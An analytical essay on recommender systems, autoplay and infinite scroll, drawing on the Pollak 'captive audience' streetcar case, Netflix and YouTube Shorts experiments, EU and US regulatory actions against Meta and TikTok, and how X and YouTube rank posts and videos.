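# Recommender systems, passive viewing and the ethics of influencing a captive audience

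## Passive viewing and what makes an audience captive

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. YouTube, Netflix, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook all use recommender systems, which together determine much of what people watch. Social scientists and computer scientists study how these systems affect viewers. Philosophers and lawyers ask what the owners of the software may do with the influence it gives them, and whether good intentions matter.

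Suppose a woman comes home at eight with a bicycle that will not change gear. She opens YouTube on her television and searches for a repair video, which lasts nine minutes. When it ends, another video starts, about a mechanic restoring a racing frame from the 1970s. It is followed by a film about a mountain stage of the Tour de France, a documentary on doping, an interview with a retired rider who has strong opinions about public health, and so on until she switches off at half past ten. Software chose seven of the eight videos she watched. She enjoyed most of them and could have stopped any of them.

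A feed is the stream of items shown to a viewer, whether a recommender system orders them or they follow a simple rule such as newest first. Autoplay starts the next item unless the viewer stops it. The countdown on Netflix lasts five seconds, according to *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 20 regular users. A companion feature, autopreview, plays something at the top of the home page before the viewer has picked anything. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares, that companies use as a measure of interest.

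Passive viewing means watching what comes next without searching for it or choosing it. Researchers can simulate it with scripts. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube's news recommendations before the 2022 French presidential election, using scripted browsers that opened the site's national news section and then let autoplay run through four further videos without clicking, liking, scrolling or searching. The researchers repeated this more than 12,000 times. Most real viewers are less passive. They skip, pause and occasionally search, so "passive" probably describes part of an evening's viewing better than it describes a type of viewer.

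### How much viewing software chooses

In January 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience that recommendations drove 70% of watch time on the site and that the average mobile session lasted more than an hour, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). CBS News' *CES* (2018) reported the same talk but put the share driven by recommendations at "more than 75 percent", so the exact number is uncertain. The 70% figure is still the best known, and researchers rely on it because they lack a newer one. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) cites it, but as a share of videos watched rather than of watch time.

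Mohan's figure also combines two kinds of viewing. In its own account of its recommendation system, YouTube names two main places where recommendations appear: the home page and the "Up Next" panel beside a video. Someone who clicks on a home page thumbnail has chosen a video, though from options that software selected, whereas someone who lets "Up Next" run has not made a choice. Both count towards the 70%, so it is closer to an upper limit on passive viewing than a measure of it.

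A newer but partial figure comes from a 2026 study by Metricool, a company that sells social-media tools. EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* reports the study's finding that 61% of unpaid views on YouTube came from the feed of Shorts, the site's short vertical videos, against 11% from subscribers and 9% from search. Because these are shares of views, a twenty-second clip counts as much as an hour-long film, and the shares of viewing time could be quite different. In May 2026 the head of YouTube said, in remarks published by its parent company Alphabet, that Americans now watch YouTube more on television sets than on any other device. The audience research firm Nielsen put YouTube's share of US viewing on television sets at a record 15.8% in August. Topping (2026) cites that number in *What we know and don't know about YouTube* and complains that people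 outside the company know very little about what people do on the site.

For Facebook and Instagram the evidence is better, because a court obtained it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused their owner, Meta, of monopolising "personal social networking". Meta answered that its apps had largely stopped being places where people look at their friends' posts, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), agreed after a trial of more than six weeks. Its opinion sets out these figures for American users:

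| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time that goes to friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share since January 2023 | down by almost a quarter | down by more than a third |
| Change in the share of time that goes to Reels since January 2023 | more than doubled | more than tripled |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | under 15% | 5% |

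The 83% of what people see on Facebook that falls outside the 17% includes posts from accounts they chose to follow, so we can't conclude that software picks all of it. It is safer to infer that software picks more than half of what Americans watch on Instagram. They spend most of their time there on Reels, the short videos that Meta introduced to compete with TikTok, and an algorithm picks every Reel from accounts the user does not follow. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time on the equivalent feed, the For You page.

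Meta supplied the underlying data, and a small share for friends' content helped its defence. In October 2026 the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). But the direction of change is hard to doubt, and the scale is very large. Meta (2026) told investors in July that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users.

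### The streetcar case

The phrase "captive audience" came to the US Supreme Court from the advertising trade. In March 1948 Capital Transit, a company with a near-monopoly of streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., began testing a service called "music as you ride". A typical vehicle had six loudspeakers and a receiver fixed to one station. By October 1949, 212 vehicles had the service. About 90% of the programming was music, 5% was news, weather and civic announcements, and 5% was advertisements. The station advertised a "guaranteed audience", and the national transit-radio company promised advertisers in a brochure that the volume would rise by about a quarter during commercials.

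Some passengers protested, and the city's Public Utilities Commission investigated. It found that 76.3% of riders surveyed aboard the vehicles favoured the radio and only 3% were firmly opposed. Drivers thought the music kept passengers "in a better mood". The Commission allowed the service to continue, and two of the objectors, Pollak and Martin, challenged the decision in court.

The District Court dismissed the passengers' case, but they won in the Court of Appeals. In *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia*, Judge Henry Edgerton (1951) wrote that passengers had once been free to read, talk, meditate or relax, and that the broadcasts had "replaced freedom of attention with forced listening". He reasoned that most people had to ride the streetcars, and that they could look away from a poster but could not shut their ears. Even if most riders liked the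 programmes, he argued, entertaining them could not justify taking away the liberty of the others.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). Justice Burton, for the majority, held that a passenger in a public vehicle does not have the privacy of a person at home, and that one objector could not override both the other riders and a regulator that had held hearings. He noted that nobody had made a substantial claim of objectionable propaganda. Justice Black agreed that the music was permissible but would have forbidden news, speeches or "propaganda of any kind". Justice Frankfurter, a rider himself, withdrew because he was too annoyed by the broadcasts to judge the case.

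Justice Douglas's dissent gave the idea its lasting form. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the case has been cited more than 1,000 times, as much for the dissent as for the ruling. Douglas granted that in one sense people ride streetcars voluntarily, but he wrote that the audience was there "as a matter of necessity, not of choice". In practice, he argued, riders had no other way to get to work, and circumstances can compel people as truly as commands do.

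### Degrees of captivity

The woman with the bicycle is not captive by Douglas's test. He contrasted the passenger with someone who hears an offensive programme at home and "can turn it off", and with a diner who can leave a restaurant. She is in her own living room with a remote control beside her. The constitutional argument does not apply to her either, because it required government involvement, and YouTube is a private company.

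Still, as Edgerton put it, the passenger could hear what the company liked or get off the car. He was captive because getting off meant a long walk or a lost job. Captivity is a matter of degree, since leaving can be more or less difficult. In the looser sense that suits feeds, a captive audience consists of people who keep receiving whatever comes because leaving or choosing takes effort. A viewer at home needs very little effort to stop on any one occasion. But autoplay means that stopping takes effort and continuing doesn't, and the viewer has to make that effort at the end of a video, often late in the evening when tired.

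Whether an audience is captive also depends on the alternatives available to it. The Meta opinion describes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as having become nearly identical in their main features, including algorithms that recommend video. A user who leaves one of them for another is still watching what software selects. She also can't easily return to a feed full of friends' posts, because people post publicly much less than they used to. An internal Meta presentation described increasing the number of friends' posts in users' feeds as "almost impossible".

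Many viewers want to be passive. Schaffner and colleagues found that their interviewees often watched alone, to escape or to manage their mood, and willingly gave Netflix some control over their time and choice of programme. The same people reported that autoplay, and the lack of any natural signal to stop, often led them to watch more than they had planned. Their willingness to give up some control does not obviously amount to consent to this extra viewing. At the time of the interviews, users could turn autoplay off only in their account settings, through a web browser. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and measuring how many minutes autoplay adds would take an experiment.

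One could object that "captive" is the wrong word for somebody who can stop by pressing a button, and that it unfairly evokes the outrage that forced listening deserves. The objection has some merit, because the wrong that Edgerton identified, making people attend against their will, is mostly absent when people watch at home. If feeds do wrong, the wrong must lie elsewhere, for instance in how the influence works on people or in who controls it.

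However, the viewer is more exposed than the passenger was in two ways. First, every passenger heard the same programme, and one who hated it had no effect on the next song. A feed adapts to each viewer, using her skips and pauses to select what comes next. This gives her some influence over what she sees, but it also gives the operator a detailed record of what keeps her watching. Second, the passenger knew that somebody else had picked the music, while a viewer may assume that a feed is a neutral view of what exists.

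### A system built to do viewers good

If people will watch whatever comes next, even for part of an evening, whoever sets the order could use that time to benefit them. A benevolent AI system, one that chooses videos for the viewer's good and not to hold their attention, might follow a repair video with a clear explanation of how gears work. It might avoid anything alarming after ten o'clock. It might show a viewer who despises the other political party a likeable portrait, between two cycling films, of a town where nearly everyone votes for that party. Such a system could teach, calm or reconcile hundreds of millions of people who hadn't asked for any of it. An operator could use the same methods to frighten people or make them loyal to a government.

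The thought experiment assumes that what people watch by default changes them, which is an empirical claim. *AI & Agency*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, describes the viewer for whom this would be most plausible. Bob leaves prison in 2025 after 37 years. He has no viewing history, doesn't know that software picks what he sees, and spends his days catching up on films and politics. The question is whether his beliefs a year later might depend on which news channel the software sends him to. Most viewers, unlike Bob, arrive with habits and opinions, and YouTube cites research suggesting that the political material people watch on its site largely reflects their existing preferences.

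Mild versions of benevolent steering already exist. YouTube lowers the ranking of what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories and false cures, and promotes news sources that its evaluators rate as authoritative. It says it may put its responsibility to society ahead of clicks and watch time. By YouTube's own count, when it began the demotions in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos that came from recommendations rather than subscriptions fell by 70%. This is decent evidence that an operator can change what people watch, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs changed.

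Outsiders will also struggle to tell a benevolent system from an ordinary one. In February 2026 Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies had deliberately made their products addictive to children. Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that he said the site "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people value. Opposing counsel confronted him with company documents that treated engagement as a priority, and had him describe the introduction of recommendations and autoplay.

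The streetcar judges in effect considered a small, benevolent system that put commuters in a better mood, and their disagreement applies fairly well to recommender systems. On Burton's reasoning, steering that most people like is acceptable if a public body supervises it. Black's reasoning would allow a system to calm its viewers with music but not to reconcile them with their opponents, since that means influencing their views. Douglas thought the purpose irrelevant. "Today the purpose is benign," he wrote, but "the vice is inherent in the system", because a loudspeaker used for cultural programmes could later be used for political ones.

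An operator of either kind can act on a passive viewer in three ways: by starting the next item, selecting it or generating it. Starting the next item mainly affects how long she watches, and it needs no recommender system, since the next episode of a series is the same for everyone. Selecting the item affects what she watches from the material that already exists. It can also make her watch for longer. Meta (2025) credited better recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook in a single quarter. Generating the item means the operator is no longer limited to existing material, because an AI system can make a video for one viewer or talk to her. Meta told investors on the same occasion that its recommendation systems would matter more as the amount of AI-created material grew.

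Each of these needs a different remedy. Turning off autoplay doesn't change what the system selects. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, instead of selecting them by predicted interest, but its videos may still start automatically. Neither setting gives a viewer control over a machine's replies once she starts talking to it.

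## Autoplay, endless scrolling and the decision to stop

On a streaming service without autoplay, a viewer who wants another episode has to start it, so doing nothing means stopping. Autoplay reverses this. On Netflix, the next episode starts unless she acts during the five-second countdown. With autoplay off, a button for the next episode still appears, but the episode doesn't start until she presses it. She has the same options either way, but with autoplay on, the next episode also starts when she is undecided, in the kitchen or asleep.

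Suppose a viewer has no strong wish to continue or stop, and reaches for the remote control at the end of one episode in four, whatever pressing it would do. Without autoplay, she continues with probability 1/4 and watches an expected (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 of an extra episode. With autoplay, she continues with probability 3/4 and watches an expected (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 extra episodes, nine times as many, though her habits are the same. Real viewers do have wishes, and someone who badly wants to see the next episode will press the button anyway, so the true effect should be much smaller.

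Netflix turns autoplay on by default and has let users turn it off only since 2020, according to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). The University of Chicago study also tested the feature on 76 people, 92% of whom typically watched on a smart television, where the setting does not exist. Those who dislike autoplay must either know that they can disable it and find the setting on another device, or stop it after every episode.

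A five-second countdown gives a viewer little time to notice that an episode is over, remember what else she meant to do that evening and find the remote. If she is late, she has to interrupt an episode that has already begun, possibly with the resolution of the previous one's cliffhanger. Autoplay also obscures what psychologists call a stopping cue, a signal that it might be time to do something else, such as the end of a chapter. Broadcast television also continued automatically, but the next programme was usually a different one, so a viewer who had come for the detective series could take the start of the news as her cue to go to bed.

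### Why a swipe is a weak choice

Endless scrolling, or infinite scroll, removes the end of the page. Older websites showed a fixed number of items and a link to page two. A feed with endless scrolling loads more items before the viewer reaches the bottom. On TikTok, Reels and Shorts, the next item is a full-screen video, which the viewer reaches by swiping.

Unlike autoplay, endless scrolling requires the viewer to act, and the Chicago researchers acknowledge that one could treat the swipe as a form of active consent. This view has some merit, because a TikTok clip usually repeats until the viewer swipes, so new videos don't keep playing after she falls asleep.

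Still, the viewer swipes without knowing what comes next, so she is leaving one video more than choosing another. She makes the same gesture whether she is bored, delighted or barely paying attention, and she makes it too often to deliberate each time. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), volunteers watched YouTube Shorts in a laboratory for up to half an hour, and the groups averaged between 54 and 94 videos. Even if everyone watched for the full half hour, that is a swipe every 19 to 34 seconds. The feed has no last video, so none of these swipes makes the viewer consider whether to stop. Pressing a button for the next episode of a series she has chosen takes no more effort, but it is a better-informed decision.

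### The Netflix experiment

People had long suspected that autoplay makes viewers watch more, but the evidence came only from interviews and diaries until the Chicago researchers ran their experiment in the summer of 2023. They recruited adults in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week, had used the same account for six months or more and had never turned autoplay off. Of 1,203 people who answered a screening survey, 262 qualified. The researchers invited 92 and got usable data from 76, half of them aged 25 to 34.

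The researchers randomly assigned 38 participants to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on. A browser extension checked that everyone kept to the assigned setting, which also applied to their televisions and phones. After 10 to 17 days (10 to 12 for nearly everyone), the participants requested their own records from Netflix, which privacy law entitles them to, and shared their viewing history with the researchers. The records provided six months of earlier viewing for comparison, and the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

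Viewing varies a good deal from week to week, so the researchers divided the six months into overlapping periods as long as the study and calculated each group's average for every period. They used these averages to work out how unusual each group's average was during the study, then compared the results for the two groups.

| | Usual level before the study | Difference with autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
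| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Time between items in a session | about 1 minute | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no significant change |

The 21 minutes in the first row is the difference between two increases, because both groups watched more during the study than before it. The researchers suggest this happened because taking part in a study about Netflix made people think about Netflix. Turning autoplay off therefore did not bring daily viewing below its earlier level, though the group would probably have watched still more with it on. The result for sessions is easier to interpret, because they stayed about as long as before with autoplay on and became clearly shorter with it off. The researchers calculated a 1.3% probability of so large a difference arising by chance.

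The extra 24 seconds between items cannot directly account for the missing 17 minutes, because a session of under an hour contains only a few episodes. People must have ended their sessions earlier, and there is no sign that they came back sooner to make up the time. This fits the view that autoplay affects the decision to stop and has little to do with how much people want to watch Netflix.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about influence is that its logs record what was playing, not whether anybody was watching. Several participants mentioned, without being asked, that they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and one played a series about puppies for the dog. Autoplay keeps the television going in both cases, so some of the 21 minutes was probably television that nobody watched, which may be bad for sleep but doesn't expose anyone to more content.

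Participants shared their accounts with two other people on average and watched alone only about half the time. The researchers used data only from each participant's own profile, but they could not tell who had decided to keep watching when participants watched with others.

The narrow sample limits how far the figures generalize. The researchers screened out light users, who may not even watch 21 minutes a day, so it would be a mistake to multiply the result by Netflix's subscribers. They also excluded everyone who had ever turned autoplay off, who were probably the people who disliked it most. Participants knew which setting they had, and those asked to turn autoplay off could guess what the researchers expected. The novelty of having to press the button also made people count episodes, an effect that might fade in a month. One participant described thinking "i had to do this 3 times so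 this is the 3rd episode".

The statistics are also somewhat weaker than they look. The overlapping periods gave 164 averages for comparison, but six months contain only about sixteen separate eleven-day periods, so the estimate of normal variation is rough. With 38 people in each group, a few who happened to discover a gripping series could noticeably move the average. Autoplay probably lengthens sessions for people like these, but it is quite uncertain whether the effect is 10 minutes or 25.

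### What viewers say about control

Before the experiment, 95% of participants agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Fewer than one in five kept track of how many episodes they had seen. 62% said they did not like things to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on.

Afterwards, about half of the group that had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. Those who wanted it back mostly mentioned convenience, such as not having to leave a comfortable bed to look for the remote, while others simply liked things the way they had been. Those who planned to leave it off valued the moment of friction between episodes. One undecided participant said the next episode often went unplayed when they were busy around the house.

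None of the participants knew the results when they answered, so we can't say that half of them weighed 21 minutes a day against convenience and chose convenience. But we shouldn't dismiss their preference as a mistake either, since people who use a television for company or to fall asleep may want what autoplay provides. The third who kept autoplay off are more informative. They had lived with the default for years but preferred the alternative after less than two weeks, so for them at least, leaving the setting alone had been poor evidence of what they wanted.

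Viewers sound less confident of their control in interviews than in the survey. Schaffner and colleagues studied the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Their 20 Netflix users said that autoplay often kept them watching longer than planned. They report that Lukoff and colleagues had earlier found the same problem on YouTube, where autoplay was a leading cause of users' feeling that they had lost control. Perhaps the same viewer can agree with a survey's general statement that she is in control, then remember a time she wasn't when an interviewer asks about a particular feature.

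A viewer's sense of agency can also differ from her actual agency. Participants in the Netflix experiment felt in control, yet they had longer sessions with autoplay on. Someone else might feel swept along by a feature that adds nothing to her viewing, because she would have pressed the button every time. Researchers can learn from interviews whether people resent autoplay, but they can only establish whether it changes people's viewing by comparing it with viewing when autoplay is off.

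### Interrupting the scroll

If endless scrolling works by removing the moment when people would decide to stop, an interruption might restore it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 84 young adults in Seoul, who watched Shorts chosen from their own viewing history in a laboratory furnished with cushions and blankets. They could watch for up to half an hour and stop whenever they liked. After every 20 videos, an app covered the screen for five seconds with either live video of the participant's face, a selfie taken earlier, the participant's name, or plain black.

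Participants who saw their names watched 94 Shorts on average, compared with 61 for the live camera, 57 for the black screen and 54 for the selfie. The researchers had intended the black screen as a neutral control, but people could see themselves dimly reflected in it, and several described the experience as *hyunta*, a Korean word for an abrupt return to reality. One participant who saw the live camera noticed their own "vacant gaze" when they were supposed to be having fun. Participants were most willing to keep using the black screen, whereas the selfie embarrassed some of them.

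This is weaker evidence for interruption than it first appears, because the app interrupted everyone. Without a group that scrolled undisturbed, the experiment can show that a name works worse than a black screen, but not that a black screen works better than no interruption. The researchers also counted videos, not minutes, and a person who skips impatiently gets through more Shorts in the same time. At 94 videos in half an hour or less, the group that saw their names may have been swiping faster instead of staying longer. A questionnaire on self-awareness also found no significant difference between the groups, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the effect comes from seeing oneself.

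In the app, videos resumed automatically after five seconds, so viewers who did nothing kept watching, as with Netflix's countdown. The pause gave people a moment to decide but left the default unchanged. A stronger intervention would have kept the screen black until the viewer asked for more, which would have reversed the default and probably annoyed people more.

### How long people watch and what they watch

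Autoplay has little opportunity to change what people watch on Netflix, because the participants spent 86% of their viewing time on series. The researchers also wanted to test whether autoplay pushed people towards the most popular titles, but the participants spent too little time watching those for a useful test.

They did find a hint that the promotional material Netflix plays automatically, such as trailers and the moving banner on the home page, influences what people choose. This material made up 46% of all items played but less than 2% of viewing time. Participants had already seen promotional material for 60% of the titles they started for the first time. Netflix presumably promotes what it expects people to like, so many would have found those titles anyway, and the 60% figure doesn't show how often promotion caused the choice.

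What a feed offers can, in turn, affect how long people stay. For *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) built a small video site where they could control the recommendations. Thirty university students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days, choosing from 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. The home page stayed the same, and only the list beside the playing video changed. For two days it offered videos from the same category, and for two days it drew evenly on all five. Half the students had the similar videos first.

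When the list offered more of the same instead of a mix, the median time per session rose from about 12 minutes to 18. Students watched only slightly more videos per session (25, compared with 23) but spent longer on each (45 seconds, compared with 34). They also went back to the home page less often, and moved directly from one video to another 73% of the time, compared with 66%.

Students left the site after 2.5% of videos in one condition and 3% in the other, so similar videos didn't make them noticeably less likely to leave at any given point. But the experiment is a poor test of the decision to stop altogether, because the students had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes a day on the site. Kim and Lee had also replaced the swipe with a click on a chosen video, to see what people selected deliberately. An actual short-video feed demands less attention, and the effect there could be larger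 or smaller.

Even so, the result suggests that recommendations, as well as autoplay, affect how long people watch. When a feed selects well, each item is harder to leave, and the longer people stay, the more items the feed can select for them. A regulator who turned off autoplay would reduce one cause of long sessions but leave the effect of recommendations in place.

### Regulators and courts

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces. This European Union law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their own design creates. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's argument that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also objected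 to autoplay and to TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover, or roughly $11 billion if it met its reported hopes for 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them.

On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. On 6 November it issued further findings about how TikTok selects videos, and argued that the For You page leads people into "rabbit holes", in which watching one video about sadness or weight loss brings many more. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight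 to what users explicitly say they want. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective. The company called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials described the TikTok case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok still has the right to respond before any final decision. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) sees consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds, because they have the same duties to assess and reduce risks.

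American litigation has concentrated on children and teenagers, and on design. One reason for the focus on design is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs may avoid that protection if they complain about the system that served forty videos in a row rather than about a harmful video. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts accepted this distinction and allowed the state's design claims against Meta to proceed. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives a timeline of this and the other American cases.

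On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, at the end of the trial in which YouTube's Cristos Goodrow testified. The verdict is under appeal. On 5 August a federal judge ruled on SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, and held that such feeds are not protected speech. The ruling matters because the companies' best constitutional argument is that a feed resembles an editor's selection, which the First Amendment would protect. The next day a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

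In the largest case, which ended in a settlement, dozens of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by young people and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing, and to change its products for teenagers in the states and territories that signed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a judgment the same day. Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways round the new controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them, but declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

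The agreement limits teenagers by default to two hours a day across both apps and blocks them between midnight and six in the morning. Only a parent can loosen either rule. By late December 2026, Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions are on by default, which may be their main advantage over Instagram's earlier "Take a Break" feature. According to Michigan Public (2026), the states accused the head of Instagram at the trial of publicly promoting that feature although very few teenagers used it.

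The rules for the feed are less strict. Also by late December, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed as their default. It must offer them the switch within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and every 90 days after that unless they disable the reminders. It may not preselect an answer. This is much better than a setting hidden in a menu. A feed of followed accounts can also run out of new posts, which might restore something like a stopping cue. But anyone who ignores the question keeps the personalised feed. Autoplay also stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off, though Meta must make the setting easy to find and let parents lock it.

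The terms of Meta's settlement omit infinite scroll, Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Other critics argue that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be obliged to reduce harm by an amount outsiders can measure. An independent auditor will receive data on how the pauses perform, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the public will not see most of it.

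Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes observers who objected from the opposite side, complaining that the states had obtained by agreement what the Constitution would have prevented a legislature or court from imposing. The August ruling on SB 976 makes that complaint somewhat less persuasive for feeds, but doesn't settle the matter for time limits and night-time blocks.

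Meta has reason to worry about its rivals, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at 9 p.m. can open TikTok. On the day of the settlement, it published a letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept equivalent obligations, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and two hours combined, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the settlement money also depends on the rivals' participation, so the states have a strong incentive to pursue them.

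Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour limit, an exception that fits poorly with the evidence on autoplay. A run of half-hour episodes is very close to what people watched in the Netflix experiment, and under the agreement a teenager could continue with one after the two hours were over, at least until midnight. The exception presumably reflects a belief that long videos are less compulsive than Reels, which may be true.

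## How a feed decides what comes next

The woman with the bicycle searched for one video, and YouTube's software chose the other seven from a collection of billions. A recommender system makes this choice in stages, because examining every video closely for every viewer would take far too much computation. It gathers a few hundred candidates, predicts how she would respond to each, combines the predictions into a score for each video and shows her the highest-scoring one. It then uses her response as data for the next prediction.

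Someone has to decide how much a minute of watching counts toward a video's score compared with a like, a complaint or the viewer's later opinion that the video was a good use of her time. More data can improve the predictions, but it can't determine what these weights should be.

### How X ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed. According to the notes released with the code in May (X, 2026), the system first looks up which accounts a user follows and what she has recently liked, shared or replied to. It collects recent posts from those accounts and also searches posts from everyone else. For that search, one model turns the user and her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers best match hers. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything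 from accounts she has blocked or muted.

A larger model estimates how likely she is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. Eleven of them count in the post's favour, including liking it, replying, sharing it, watching its video and simply lingering. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

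score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The four hostile actions have negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the feed and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It picks the top posts and checks them for spam and violence.

On 13 August X also published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post then counted as much as 40 likes. By December the figure was about 28, based on the weights Mick took from the latest release for *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. In that release, a like added 0.708 points and "not interested" subtracted 55.72, up from 43.2 in August.

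If only those two actions mattered, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" would score 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.015. A duller post with a 5% chance of a like and no chance of "not interested" would score 0.035 and appear first. The penalty is less extreme than it looks, because so few people press "not interested" that a small weight would have almost no effect. Still, X increased the penalty by 29% in under four months, and that alone changed what people saw.

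Published code has limits as evidence. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considered an earlier release less transparent than one might assume. Older versions had revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, but a preference that a large model has learned from data doesn't appear as a line of code. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

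### What language models do

X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model released by the AI company xAI. Social Media Today reported in January that, according to Musk, the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025. X's engineers no longer write rules about which features of a post matter, because the model learns this from the sequence of each user's actions. But the model still predicts actions, and people at X still choose how much weight each predicted action gets.

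By October 2025, YouTube was using a language model to help gather candidate videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted its Gemini model for this stage, where it worked alongside an older model that still contributed to most of the recommendations people saw. Cristos Goodrow, who testified at the Los Angeles trial, is a co-author. Each video gets a short code that reflects its content and which other videos people watch along with it. The model takes the codes of roughly the last 100 videos a viewer watched, together with other information about her, and generates the code of a video she might watch next, much as a chatbot generates the next word. More than 95% of the codes it generates belong to real videos. Other software still did the final ranking, and the researchers named ranking as a possible next step.

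Training also involves a judgement about value. The model learns from videos that people clicked on, but the engineers select those examples using a "handcrafted reward signal", so some clicks count for more than others. The model learns only from what viewers encountered. If YouTube never offers the woman a film about how gears work, it will have no record of whether she would have watched it.

Which model did better depends on the measure. For longer videos, people clicked on the Gemini-based model's suggestions 42% more often than on the older model's. They watched 28% fewer minutes per view but a 32% larger share of each video, presumably because the videos were shorter. Multiplying clicks by minutes per view (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02) suggests that viewing time per suggestion was about the same for both models.

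### Six minutes or four

A company may want to entertain people, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that such a broad goal doesn't determine which post a system should show to whom. The company has to replace it with something measurable.

Suppose a system is choosing between two videos. It expects video A to hold the viewer for 6 minutes and video B for 4. From surveys, it also predicts that 30% of viewers will later call A worthwhile, compared with 80% for B. If it ranks by minutes, A wins. Now let the score be

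minutes + w × share who call it worthwhile.

A scores 6 + 0.3w and B scores 4 + 0.8w. B scores higher when 0.5w is greater than 2, that is, when w is greater than 4.

The value of w is the number of minutes of viewing an operator will give up for one more satisfied viewer. If each video is shown to 1,000 people, A produces 6,000 minutes of viewing and 300 people who are glad they watched, while B produces 4,000 minutes and 800 such people. Choosing B loses 2,000 minutes and gains 500 satisfied viewers, or 4 minutes for each. An operator who sets w at 5 rather than 3 has decided that a satisfied viewer is worth those 4 minutes.

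Better predictions would make the 6, the 4, the 30% and the 80% more accurate, but they would not determine the right w. An operator could test different values and keep the one that brings the most people back the next month. That would replace a judgement about satisfaction with the judgement that return visits are what matters.

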